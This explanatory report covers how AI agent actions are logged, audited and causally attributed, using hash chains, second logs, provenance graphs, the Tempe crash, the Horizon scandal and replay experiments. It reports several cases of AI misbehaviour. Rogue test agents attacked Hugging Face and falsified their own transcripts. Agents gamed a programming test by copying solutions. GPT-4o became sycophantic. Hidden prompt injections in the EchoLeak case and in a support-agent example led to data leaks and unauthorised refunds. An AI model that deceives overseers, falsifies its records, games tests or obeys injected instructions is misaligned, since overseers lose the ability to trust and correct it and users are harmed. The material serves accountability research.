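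Both tricks fail if somebody outside the shop already holds the original h_4. The new chain ends in a different hash, and the editor can't find false events that lead to the old one. So the chain proves that nobody has altered, removed or reordered the entries up to h_4 since the outsider received it. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or cut short the log, but this is true only with an outside copy of the last hash, which they mention as an option for stronger protection.

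The outsider could be the shop's accountant, who receives one hash by email each evening, which doesn't reveal the customer's letter. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) discusses more formal arrangements, such as timestamping services, which certify that a hash existed at a certain time, and public logs that anyone can add to but nobody can delete from. It also warns that if an operator keeps the only log within its own systems, outsiders must still trust that operator.

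Many systems add digital signatures. A signer uses a secret key to compute a signature from an entry, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. This shows which key signed the entry, which helps when several companies write to one log. Nian and colleagues rank the protection of records on four levels, from none through append-only and hash-chained to signed. Their scale leaves out who holds the key, which can matter more than the level, because a shop that signs its own log can rewrite the log and sign it again. Nian and colleagues also point out that a signature added in June can't show that nobody changed the record in May.

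### Entries that were false from the start

A hash chain protects whatever the software wrote, including mistakes and fabrications. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* by altering the scaffold of aider, a coding agent. In 14 runs the scaffold left the model's reply out of its log, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had not written. The log had a hash chain, which verified in all 28 runs.

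Logs can also omit actions unintentionally. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a widely used scaffold for coding agents, as released. It accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, the scaffold refused them, asked for a single call, and stored neither the reply nor its own refusal. Because of this and one other kind of refusal, tool calls were missing from the logs of 19 of 28 runs with one model. Across the whole study, only 33 of 365 unaltered logs would have misled a reader, but a reader could not tell from a log whether it was one of them.

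Reading logs more carefully does not reliably reveal alterations. Dai and colleagues made one small change to each of 115 logs, then asked three language models and a panel of people whether each log had been altered. The model that best distinguished altered logs from originals flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. The people, by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals.

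They had much more success comparing the scaffold's log with a second log, kept outside the scaffold, that recorded everything passing between the scaffold and the model. An event that appears only in the second log was left out of the scaffold's log, and one that appears only in the scaffold's log was invented. In a test whose rules they fixed before the logs existed, this comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered logs. Hardly any current software offers such a check. In all sixteen agent frameworks they examined, only the scaffold wrote the log. They relied on a language model to read the source code for this finding, but a model from a second company also found no framework with a log that outsiders could check.

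Zhao gives a general argument for why a second writer is necessary. Suppose the shop claims that a manager approved every refund above 200 dollars in March. In one version of March, the agent paid 40 such refunds, all with approval. In another, it paid the same 40 and one more without approval, which its scaffold failed to log. The agent's log is identical in both versions, including its hashes and signatures. No method that relies on this log alone can tell the two apart, so none can justify the claim. The claim is easier to disprove, because that takes only one confirmed March refund above 200 dollars and a complete list of approvals that doesn't include it.

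For refunds, the payment company is the natural second writer because every payment passes through it. The owner can check that every refund in the agent's log appears on the company's statement, and that every refund on the statement appears in the log. The statement won't show actions that bypass the company, such as issuing gift vouchers through another system. *Notarized Agents* (2026) describes a more general version, in which each online service signs a receipt for every request an agent sends it. If there are no receipts, the agent may have done nothing, or it may have used services that don't issue them. A service could also collude with the agent's operator and sign false receipts.

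A second log kept by the same organization would reveal faults in the scaffold, as in Dai and colleagues' experiment, but it would not convince a court that suspects the organization itself. How independent whoever keeps the second log must be depends on who is under suspicion.

### Current practice, cost and missing logs

Nian and colleagues support their proposal with three measurements. For the first, they scanned the source code of six open-source agent projects, including SWE-agent, with a program that looks for security weaknesses. It reported 617 findings and classed 269 of them as critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted text from the model without checking it. Nian and colleagues argue that a system with unchecked inputs can't be relied on to produce trustworthy logs, so they treat these weaknesses as a sign of poor auditability.

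This evidence is indirect, because the scan did not examine any logs. The count may also include many false alarms. When Nian and colleagues ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, a popular personal assistant, an automatic filter dismissed 615 of its 680 findings as probably harmless. Most of the dismissed findings came from OpenClaw's deliberate policy of trusting its plug-ins, so the proportion may differ elsewhere, but the true count could still be below 617. Dai and colleagues' survey of sixteen frameworks addresses auditability more directly.

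For the second measurement, Nian and colleagues timed a checkpoint that they placed between the model's tool calls and the tools. It inspects each call, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide, and writes a signed, hash-chained entry. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were under about 23 milliseconds. A language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to reply, so users would not notice the delay. The checkpoint blocked all 48 attacks that the team had collected and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The attack result is weak evidence of how well the checkpoint would stop attackers who know how it works, but the timing is good evidence that the need for speed does not justify poor logs. At the shop, such a checkpoint would have held the 900-dollar call until a manager responded.

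For the third, they asked what an auditor can recover from the final text alone when the logs are gone. Their method slightly shifts each agent's choice of words as it writes, in a pattern that depends on a secret key. Someone with the key can later work out which agent probably wrote which passage. With four to six agents working together, the method assigned about 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. When the team removed all the agents' names, a separate measure of attribution fell to between 21% and 24%, compared with at most about 4% for other methods.

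The operator must set this method up in advance, so it is closer to keeping a hidden log than to recovering a record from nothing. It can't restore a missing approval. The refund case involved a single agent, so the method would show only that the agent had written its own emails. Nian and colleagues built all three tools and acknowledge that they have not yet audited one real system from start to finish.

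### Provenance graphs

A log lists events in time order, but auditors often want to know how the events depend on one another. If version 12 of the refund policy contained a misprint, the owner would want to find every payment that resulted from it. PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, describes where data came from. It has three basic classes: entities, which are pieces of data; activities, which are processes; and agents, which are the people or software responsible for them. Standard relations record which entities an activity used, which activity generated an entity, and which agent was associated with an activity.

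*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extended the standard to AI agents by adding classes for tool calls, model runs, prompts and responses. In its terms, the refund call was informed by a model run, which used a prompt and generated a response. An auditor who started at version 12 and followed the prompts that contained it would then find all the payments.

Souza and colleagues use the example of a metal 3D printer under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Sensors measure each layer, a simulation predicts the results of different settings, and a language model chooses the settings for the next layer. One bad choice can affect thousands of later layers, so an engineer who finds a flaw needs to trace it back to the decision that introduced it. Souza and colleagues showed that their software could build the graph and answer this kind of question.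 They had not yet traced a fault in a real part because the live link between the sensors and the simulation was unfinished.

A link in such a graph does not necessarily mean that one item justifies another. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes evidence that supports a decision from information that merely influences it. For example, a false note in an agent's memory can cause an action without giving any good reason for it. The customer's sentence about the manager is also information of this kind.

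The link "used" means only that the prompt contained the email. Establishing that the email had any influence would take a rerun test. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their audit trails, which record the order of events but not whether one caused another.

### Logs that only engineers can use

Most agent logs exist because engineers need them to find faults. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about agents and noted which safeguards each clearly described. Records of the agent's actions were described in 37, but a checkpoint before consequential actions in only 6 and a way to undo or repair the effects in 2. Only one described how a person could challenge an action and have it reviewed, and it was a general work on contestable AI, not a description of an agent.

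One person did the coding, and the companies behind these systems may have procedures they don't publish. There is also little reason for a research paper to describe a complaints office. The counts therefore measure what public documents describe, not how common such safeguards are. Even so, the gap between 37 and 1 is too wide to come mainly from coding errors.

An agent can affect people who never chose to use it. Suppose the refund agent wrongly marks a customer's account as fraudulent. The shop's engineers can read every step, but the customer sees only that her next order has failed, and she may not know that an agent was involved. Shi and DiFranzo propose giving each consequential action an identifier and showing different people different views of the same record. The customer would see the action, the shop's stated reason for it, the name of the organisation responsible and a way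 to have the action corrected. An auditor would also see the policy version and the approvals. Both views would carry the same identifier, which would make it hard for the shop to give the customer and the auditor conflicting accounts.

### The privacy cost of full logs

Separate views also limit how much each reader learns about other people. The refund agent's full prompts contain customers' names, addresses and complaints, and perhaps a medical reason for returning a product. They may also show how quickly each manager answers requests for approval, which the shop could use to monitor its staff. Ojewale and colleagues therefore advise companies to favor data about events, such as times and versions, over the text itself, to black out personal details, and to record who reads the log.

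This advice conflicts with the needs of an investigation. A shop that keeps only the hash of a prompt can later confirm that a copy is genuine, but it can't rebuild the prompt from the hash, so it can't run a rerun test. Hashing also doesn't always hide the data. Anyone could hash every amount up to 1,000 dollars in a moment and see which one matches, unless the software adds a secret random number before hashing.

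Deletion is also difficult, because removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a proposal for controlling what agents may do, offers a partial solution. The software encrypts the sensitive content of each entry and can later erase that content while keeping the entry, so the chain can still be verified. The shop could keep full prompts until the period for disputing a refund has passed and then erase the text. An auditor could still see that the agent paid 900 dollars at 14:02 under version 12, but nobody could test explanations of why it did so. Nian and colleagues mention similar techniques but acknowledge that they have not established which ones preserve enough detail for an audit.

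## What have investigators learned from records, and where did the records fall short?

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental software, and an Uber employee sat at the wheel as a safety driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had access to the software's stored data, video from inside and outside the car, the log from a dashboard tablet, and Volvo's built-in data recorders.

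### The last six seconds in Tempe

Uber's software used laser sensors, radar and cameras to detect objects. It labelled each one as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", predicted where it would go, and stored both the label and the prediction. The timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) runs as follows:

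| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | The car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Drives on at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | Drives on |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Drives on |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Drives on |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and the next lane | Drives on |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Drives on |
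| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Drives on |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way | Plans to steer around the object |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane | Can no longer steer around it; holds back from braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |

The software never labelled the woman as a pedestrian. That mistake alone need not have killed her, because she was walking steadily across the road and her earlier positions showed that she was heading into the car's path. But Uber had designed the software to discard an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed, so each time it relabelled her, it treated her as an object that had just appeared. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary, and it expected a bicycle in a traffic lane to travel along the lane. Even the right label might not have been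 enough, because the software did not expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk and could predict such a crossing only after tracking someone as a pedestrian for a while.

The log also led investigators to the rules for braking. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so in an emergency the software waited one second before it acted. It then braked hard only if it could avoid the collision without decelerating at more than 7 metres per second squared. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even if hard braking would have made the impact less severe. Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the speed of impact to below 10 mph in the other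 three.

People had chosen all these rules, and the NTSB could judge the choices without examining what a neural network had computed. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the company trained its safety drivers to watch for people crossing outside crosswalks. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed a risk it should have expected.

The safety driver told investigators that she had been using the dashboard tablet just before the crash. The tablet's log showed no interaction during the last 19 minutes, and her phone records showed that the phone had been streaming a video for the whole trip. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of its drivers among the contributing factors. The NTSB does not assign blame, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages, so a court deciding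 whether Uber or the driver was liable had to reach its own findings.

Volvo's recorders independently confirmed Uber's data on the car's speed and movement, but they did not store the labels. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber supplied a summary of the relevant data and, when asked, a playback from which investigators built the timeline. One of the three people in the group responsible for that report worked for Uber, and another for Volvo. The sequence of labels therefore depends on Uber's honesty, but it is still credible because it exposed serious faults in Uber's own design.

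The investigation did not explain why the software took a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle. In one passage the NTSB attributes the missing pedestrian label to the lack of a crosswalk. But by its own description of the design, the crosswalk affected where the software expected a pedestrian to go, and the software could label people as pedestrians away from crosswalks. In another passage the NTSB says only that identifying objects is "a challenging task for any ADS" (automated driving system), which is true across the industry but does not explain this car's error.

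Uber replayed the sensor data through a September 2018 version of its software. It reported that the new version recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. Because Uber had changed several things at once, the replay could not show what had caused the wrong labels. Some repairs didn't depend on knowing the cause, because software that keeps an object's earlier positions is safer whatever makes the labels change. But the timeline could not show which other people the old software would have mislabelled.

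### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The Tempe records appear to have been accurate, but Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting software, produced some that were wrong. It showed money missing from local branches, and the Post Office accused the sub-postmasters who ran them. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) acknowledges that courts wrongly convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters on evidence that was false because of faults in Horizon.

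A hash chain would only have preserved the false figures. A theft and a software fault can produce the same entry in the accounts, so nobody could tell them apart from the entry alone. A court needed other evidence, such as a cash count, a bank statement or the history of faults in the software. A sub-postmaster could count her cash, but the Post Office and its supplier held the history of faults.

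A change in the law made this imbalance worse. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 barred courts in England and Wales from accepting a computer document as evidence of a fact without proof that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document's accuracy. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section without a replacement. Since 2000 criminal courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. If a defendant shows that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution must prove that it worked. But to show this, the defendant usually needs technical evidence that someone else holds.

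Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* quotes a 2023 study of the sources that the Law Commission had cited in favour of repeal. The study concluded that the Commission had misunderstood or misrepresented the main sources, and that the experts it cited had all wanted courts to focus on whether computer evidence was reliable.

The government says the presumption was not the main cause of the scandal. According to the technology news site DIGIT, it believes that the convictions resulted from deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and that no change to the presumption would protect against a party that misleads the court. That is correct but incomplete, because the presumption allowed prosecutors to say nothing about whether Horizon worked. If they had been required to show that it did, they would have had to look for its faults before trial, and to hide what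 they found they would have had to actively mislead the court.

Reform of the presumption has been slow. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on it between January and April 2025. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records an attempt in the House of Lords to abolish it. Under the proposed clause, a court could have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment on 10 March 2026, which left the presumption in place. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, had met the minister and got the impression that she intended to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead.

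Arbuthnot also cited a letter from the minister about how other countries handle such evidence. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered. Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols before courts rely on their output, and India has a strict statutory process for authenticating evidence. Arbuthnot remarked that criminal justice in those countries had not ground to a halt.

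The Ministry wants any reform to cover evidence that software generates, including evidence from AI, but not material that a device merely captures, such as emails and photographs. In the refund agent's files, the customer's email is captured material. If a carelessly designed scaffold let the model fill in an approval field from that email, the field would be software-generated evidence. A court that presumed the field was correct would repeat the error of the Horizon trials, even though the email was genuine.

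### Who decides what investigators see

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, but only the period from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, mainly from that week. The activity that led to the attack had begun in May, so the independent analysis did not cover its first weeks. The agents had also falsified some transcripts of their own activity.

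METR called the arrangement an excellent precedent, and few outside investigators have had access to so much material. But METR and Redwood had access by invitation from the company whose conduct was in question, while the NTSB has a mandate from Congress to investigate accidents. The company also set the dates they worked within. If the shop's supplier offered the owner its logs for only the afternoon of the refund, she could check the payment but not whether the supplier had received warnings a month earlier.

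### From the log to the agent's mistake

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) set out what an investigator should ask for, adapting methods that aviation and other safety-critical industries use to study human error. They sort the possible causes of an incident into three groups. System factors, such as training data, the standing instructions in the prompt and the scaffold, stay the same from one use to the next. Contextual factors, such as an unclear task, a broken tool or a malicious web page, are specific to one occasion. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent handled what it was given.

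Any good log of an agent holds prompts, outputs, versions and settings. To investigate system and contextual factors, Ezell and colleagues also want the inputs and outputs of filters and any additional models, and a history of changes to the model and scaffold. For tools, investigators need the permissions the agent had and the state of the tool before and after use, such as the contents of a shopping cart. For serious incidents, they may need the original system, with access to the model's internals, to reconstruct what happened.

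Providers soon delete much of this material. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for the companies to store nothing unless the law required it. If the shop relied on such a provider's copies, the records of a refund paid on the first of the month might be gone by the time the owner read the monthly accounts. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer when an agent makes purchases or financial decisions, even if nobody has reported a problem.

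Their third group goes beyond the record and divides an agent's work into four functions: observation, understanding, decision-making and action. The refund could have resulted from a failure in any of them. The agent may have overlooked the sentence about the 200-dollar limit, or noticed it but mistaken the customer's claim for an approval. It may have recognised that there was no approval and paid anyway, or planned to refer the request to a manager and called the wrong tool. All four explanations are consistent with the entry "refund, 900 dollars, 14:02".

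Ezell and colleagues call cognitive errors "an analytic category" that suggests hypotheses, and they don't assume that agents think as people do. But they also describe these errors as observable flaws in an agent's output or behaviour, which overstates what can be observed. An investigator can observe the payment and its conflict with the policy, but "misunderstood the email" is an inference about what happened between the prompt and the tool call. A reasoning trace may help an investigator choose among the four explanations, though Ezell and colleagues warn that such traces are not always faithful.

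Ezell and colleagues studied EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal private information. Microsoft fixed the weakness after researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public documents whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's requests or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. Clearer marking of untrusted text might help with the first fault but not the second.

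Even investigators with full access to records may be unable to determine what caused a problem. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company had its training records and change history, but could say only that a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial on their own "may have played a part." The records narrowed the search to those changes, but OpenAI would have needed experiments to measure how much each one contributed.

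### Reading thousands of steps

Investigators must also read the records they obtain, and an agent can take thousands of steps and write millions of tokens on a single task. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that this reading is worth the effort because the final result is often misleading. Logs have revealed that some agents passed a programming test by copying the solution from the project's history, and that others refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount.

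Kirgis and colleagues tried their approach on a test in which agents deal with simulated airline customers. One measure credits an agent with a task only if the agent succeeds in all five attempts. They found from the logs that this measure had understated the best agents' performance by nearly 50% because of errors and ambiguities in the tasks, including mistakes by the software that played the customers. They also found failures that the scores had hidden and that would probably be disastrous in real use.

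They describe log analysis methods as imperfect. Reconstructing what an agent saw can be difficult because its instructions come from the test, the scaffold and the company that provides the model. Results can also vary when a language model does the judging. Investigators often need such a model to search and summarise transcripts that are too long for people to read, but it can miss an important step or report one that isn't there. The models in Dai and colleagues' experiment similarly missed many altered logs.

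Kirgis and colleagues advise deciding in advance what the analysis has to establish, because that determines which errors matter. Suppose, with invented figures, that the shop has a model read the logs of 10,000 refunds, 20 of which broke the rule on approvals. The model catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the proper refunds, so it flags about 118 refunds, 18 of them real violations. A person can check those 118 in a day or two and throw out the false alarms, but nobody will check the two violations that the model missed. The 18 are enough if the owner wants examples to show the supplier, but the analysis can't support a claim to her insurer that there were no others.

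### Where the trail leaves the code

Decisions in large systems are also hard to trace because they may pass through dozens of services. In 2023 the social network X published much of the code that chooses which posts its users see, and it released a major update in 2025. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) used this release to test how far an outsider could trace a decision. Reading all of the code in order, about 615,000 lines, was impractical, so they started from the timeline a user sees and traced each part back to whatever supplied it.

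At 13 places on the route that live posts take, the published code depended on a model, a service, a list of labels or a setting that X had not released. Bekavac and Mayer graded the components by how much an outsider could see. For some, the code and its values were both public. For others, the code was public but X could set the values elsewhere. One such value, which reduces the prominence of posts from accounts a user doesn't follow, is 0.75 in the published code, but X may use a different number in practice. For a third group, an outsider could see only that the code called a hidden service, and for a fourth, only a name. The components that decide which posts X removes and how it ranks the rest fell into these last two grades.

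The 2025 update widened the gap by using X's language model, Grok, to help moderate, annotate and rank posts. The code shows where the system attaches Grok's annotations to a post, but the prompts and weights that produce them are not public. An auditor can therefore trace a post to the point where a neural network evaluates it, but cannot examine how the network produces its result.

Published code can also mislead by including too much. The release still contained code from 2023 that the 2025 system no longer used. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references to settings in this old code, which they would have counted as further gaps if they had not checked whether the live system could reach them. They also note that outsiders cannot confirm that a company runs the code it publishes.

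The code describes what X's system could do with any post. To learn why one post vanished on a particular day, a user also needs the values in force that day and the annotation that Grok returned. If X stored them, an auditor could establish that the system removed the post because Grok had marked it as spam. The auditor still would not know why Grok marked it as spam, just as the Tempe timeline gives the label "vehicle" without the reason for it.

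## Can running the system again show what made it act?

An auditor with access to X's system could learn something about why Grok marked the post as spam without examining the inside of the network. She could resubmit the post with one link removed and see whether Grok still marked it as spam. Rerun tests like this are a third kind of evidence, between the record and the mechanistic account. They show more about causes than a log does, because they compare what the system does with and without some part of the input, but they don't show what happens inside the network.

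### Two hundred runs of one email

To restore the refund agent to the moment before it decided, the engineer needs the stored prompt, the model version, the sampling settings and everything the tools had returned. She then runs the agent many times with the sentence about the manager and many times without it, and compares how often it pays the refund.

Suppose the system pays the refund in 83 of 100 runs with the sentence and in 4 of 100 without it. These figures are invented. An earlier set had 6 payments without the sentence, and chance could easily produce the difference between 4 and 6. The refund tool has to be a dummy during the test, because 87 real payments would cost the shop $78,300.

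The payment rate was 0.83 with the sentence (p1) and 0.04 without it (p0), a difference of 79 points. The standard error of the difference is √(p1(1 − p1)/100 + p0(1 − p0)/100), about 0.042, which gives a 95% interval of about 71 to 87 points. The sentence clearly made a large difference to how often the agent pays on this email.

The unedited runs are as necessary as the edited ones. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a method for diagnosing agent failures, restores a state by repeating the agent's recorded actions and checks that every observation matches the recorded one byte for byte. It then compares each changed action with a rerun of the original, which it calls a placebo. If the refund agent had paid in only 5 of its unedited runs, either the payment at 14:02 was an unlikely outcome or the engineer had restored the wrong state.

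What the test shows depends on the edit. Instead of deleting the sentence, the engineer could move it from the customer's email to a reply from the order system, where an approval would count. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) lists this kind of swap as one of four useful edits. It cites an experiment in which moving the same false claim between the model's own thoughts and other sources changed how often models corrected it by 23 to 93 points. If the refund agent paid equally often wherever the approval came from, the shop would know that the agent ignores the distinction its policy depends on.

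### Finding the step that mattered

Many agents take dozens of steps before anything goes wrong. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a support agent that reads a customer's message containing a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. The tool call moved the money, but the agent had already made the decision in an earlier step. Language models are poor at finding the decisive step by reading the finished transcript. On Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, the best of them named the right step about 14% of the time.

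For each step, Shah's method repeatedly has the model choose again from the same state and runs the agent to the end. An early step can look important just because redoing it also redoes every later choice. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which a fresh choice still clearly changes how often the run ends badly, and considers the agent committed after that step.

This rule fails when two steps cause a failure only together. Redoing either one prevents the failure, so each seems fully to blame. For such cases, Shah averages a step's effect over many combinations of keeping or redoing the other steps. This average is called the Shapley value. In a simulated system where two steps had to go wrong together, those steps scored 0.44 and 0.45, and a third, irrelevant step scored about 0. The published tests use only simulated systems with known causes, so it is still uncertain how well the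 method works on real failures.

After two runs diverge, their final outcomes can still be compared, but comparing them step by step soon becomes meaningless. Aghzal and colleagues removed the action their web agent had chosen and let the agent continue. At the next step, it took the same action as in the original run in only 28% of cases, and the two runs were often on quite different web pages.

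### The payment at 14:02

The dispute is about a single payment, and the customer may say that the agent would have made it anyway. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity (PN) as the probability that an effect would not have occurred without the cause, given that both did occur. Rates from an experiment do not determine PN exactly, but they set a lower bound:

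PN ≥ (p1 − p0)/p1 = 0.79/0.83 ≈ 0.95

Of every 100 runs with the sentence, 83 end in payment. Without the sentence, the same 100 runs would have produced about 4 payments. PN is lowest, at about 95% (79/83), if all 4 are among the 83, because the other 79 then paid only because of the sentence. It is highest, at 100%, if all 4 are among the 17 runs that did not pay, because all 83 then paid only because of the sentence.

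That lower bound is estimated from 200 runs, and allowing for sampling error alone, its true value could be as low as about 87%. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) develops confidence intervals for such bounds.

Courts have often asked whether the cause at least doubles the risk (p1/p0 above 2). Tian and Pearl show that this is a cautious version of "more probable than not", because PN must exceed one half when the ratio is above 2. In the refund case the ratio is about 21. If the agent had paid in 50 of 100 runs without the sentence, the ratio would be 1.66 and PN could be anything from 40% to 60%. More reruns would measure the two rates more precisely but would not show where in that range PN lies.

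The bound holds only if nothing else differs systematically between the runs with the cause and those without it. The engineer ensures this by making the edit herself. She must also assume that the disputed run was an ordinary member of the set she reran, and in Tian and Pearl's invented lawsuit over a drug, the equivalent assumption fails badly. In a trial, 16 of 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 of 1,000 without it, so the formula gives only 12.5%. Data on patients who chose for themselves whether to take the drug raise PN to 100%, because they show that the patients who would have died anyway had avoided it. Similarly, if the agent's prompt at 14:02 contained a note from an earlier conversation that the scaffold did not store, the 95% figure applies to a different prompt.

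PN equals exactly 95% only if the sentence never prevents a payment that the agent would otherwise have made, a condition Tian and Pearl call monotonicity. This condition is doubtful here because an unsupported claim of approval might make the agent more suspicious in some runs.

The calculation also assumes that the model received the sentence. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) multiplies the probability of causation by the probability of exposure when exposure is uncertain. If the scaffold sometimes cuts long emails, and there is an 80% chance, given the payment, that the model received the sentence, the probability of causation falls from 95% to 76%. A stored copy of the full prompt would show whether the model received it.

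### Replaying the same random numbers

Knowing both rates exactly would still leave PN uncertain, because different programs can produce the same rates, and no number of ordinary reruns could tell those programs apart. Suppose for simplicity that the agent's choice depends on one random number u between 0 and 1. One program always checks the payment option first, so it pays when u is below 0.83 with the sentence and below 0.04 without it. Runs with u below 0.04 would pay either way, so PN is 95%. Another program checks the more likely option first. With the sentence, it also pays when u is below 0.83, but without the sentence it refuses when u is below 0.96 and pays above that. No value of u leads to payment in both cases, so PN is 100%.

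In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) make the general point that saying what a particular run would have done requires specifying how the software turns probabilities into tokens. They assume that it adds a random number from a Gumbel distribution to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) reuses the random numbers from the original run with a changed input. If nobody stored those numbers, Ravfogel and colleagues draw values consistent with the text the model wrote.

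The results depend on that assumption. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that the method always makes the original token more likely in the rerun than a fresh draw would. If the refund case is treated as one choice between two options, this effect is small, raising the chance that the agent would have paid anyway from 4% to 4.8%. But a long reply contains hundreds of such choices. If the shop had stored the real random numbers and knew how its software used them, it would not need to assume a method.

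### Why exact replay is difficult

Storing the random numbers helps little if the rest of the system has changed. The developer may have withdrawn the model version that ran at 14:02, and a rerun on its successor tests a different network. The text of a web page the agent read may also have changed. Shah excludes tools with real side effects and replaces them with imitations, which may not respond exactly as the real tools did.

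A saved state can also be incomplete without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools failed at random, then restored each one five times. They used a fixed script to choose the actions, so that a language model could not introduce variation. The five copies of each state agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved file had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that position too, every copy matched the original. Copies can therefore agree with one another even when the restoration is wrong. Checking only the final results would have missed the fault, because they did not change in any of these runs.

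Rounding can also make a rerun produce different text. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server handles many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds the numbers for each request. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and all later text then follows from a different word.

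In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* measured the effect. The lab's researchers sent Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, the setting at which software always picks the most likely token. They got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's place of birth, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the researchers replaced the routines that added numbers in varying orders, all 1,000 texts were the same. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the replacement routines took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

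Two widely used programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, now offer modes based on this approach. SGLang's mode also accepts a seed for each request, so that random draws can repeat. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that it slows the program by about 34% on average. But Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, found that neither program's mode always gives identical token scores. On Llama 3.1-8B, three of the four configurations they tested gave identical scores in every comparison. On Gemma 3-4B, all four showed differences, some of which arose when the server split a prompt into pieces or reused earlier work. Small differences in scores don't necessarily change the text. Their own program, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. They also used a computer to prove that its scheduling and arithmetic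 preserve the scores, assuming that the model and set-up stay fixed and that some components, such as the compiler, work correctly.

The slowdown still discourages everyday use. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for repeatable output could slow a whole batch and cut a server's throughput by 56%, and suggested that this may be why such modes are used mainly for debugging and verification. *CoRun* (2026) later controlled the size of the batches instead of replacing all the routines, and raised throughput by 15% to 324% over that approach.

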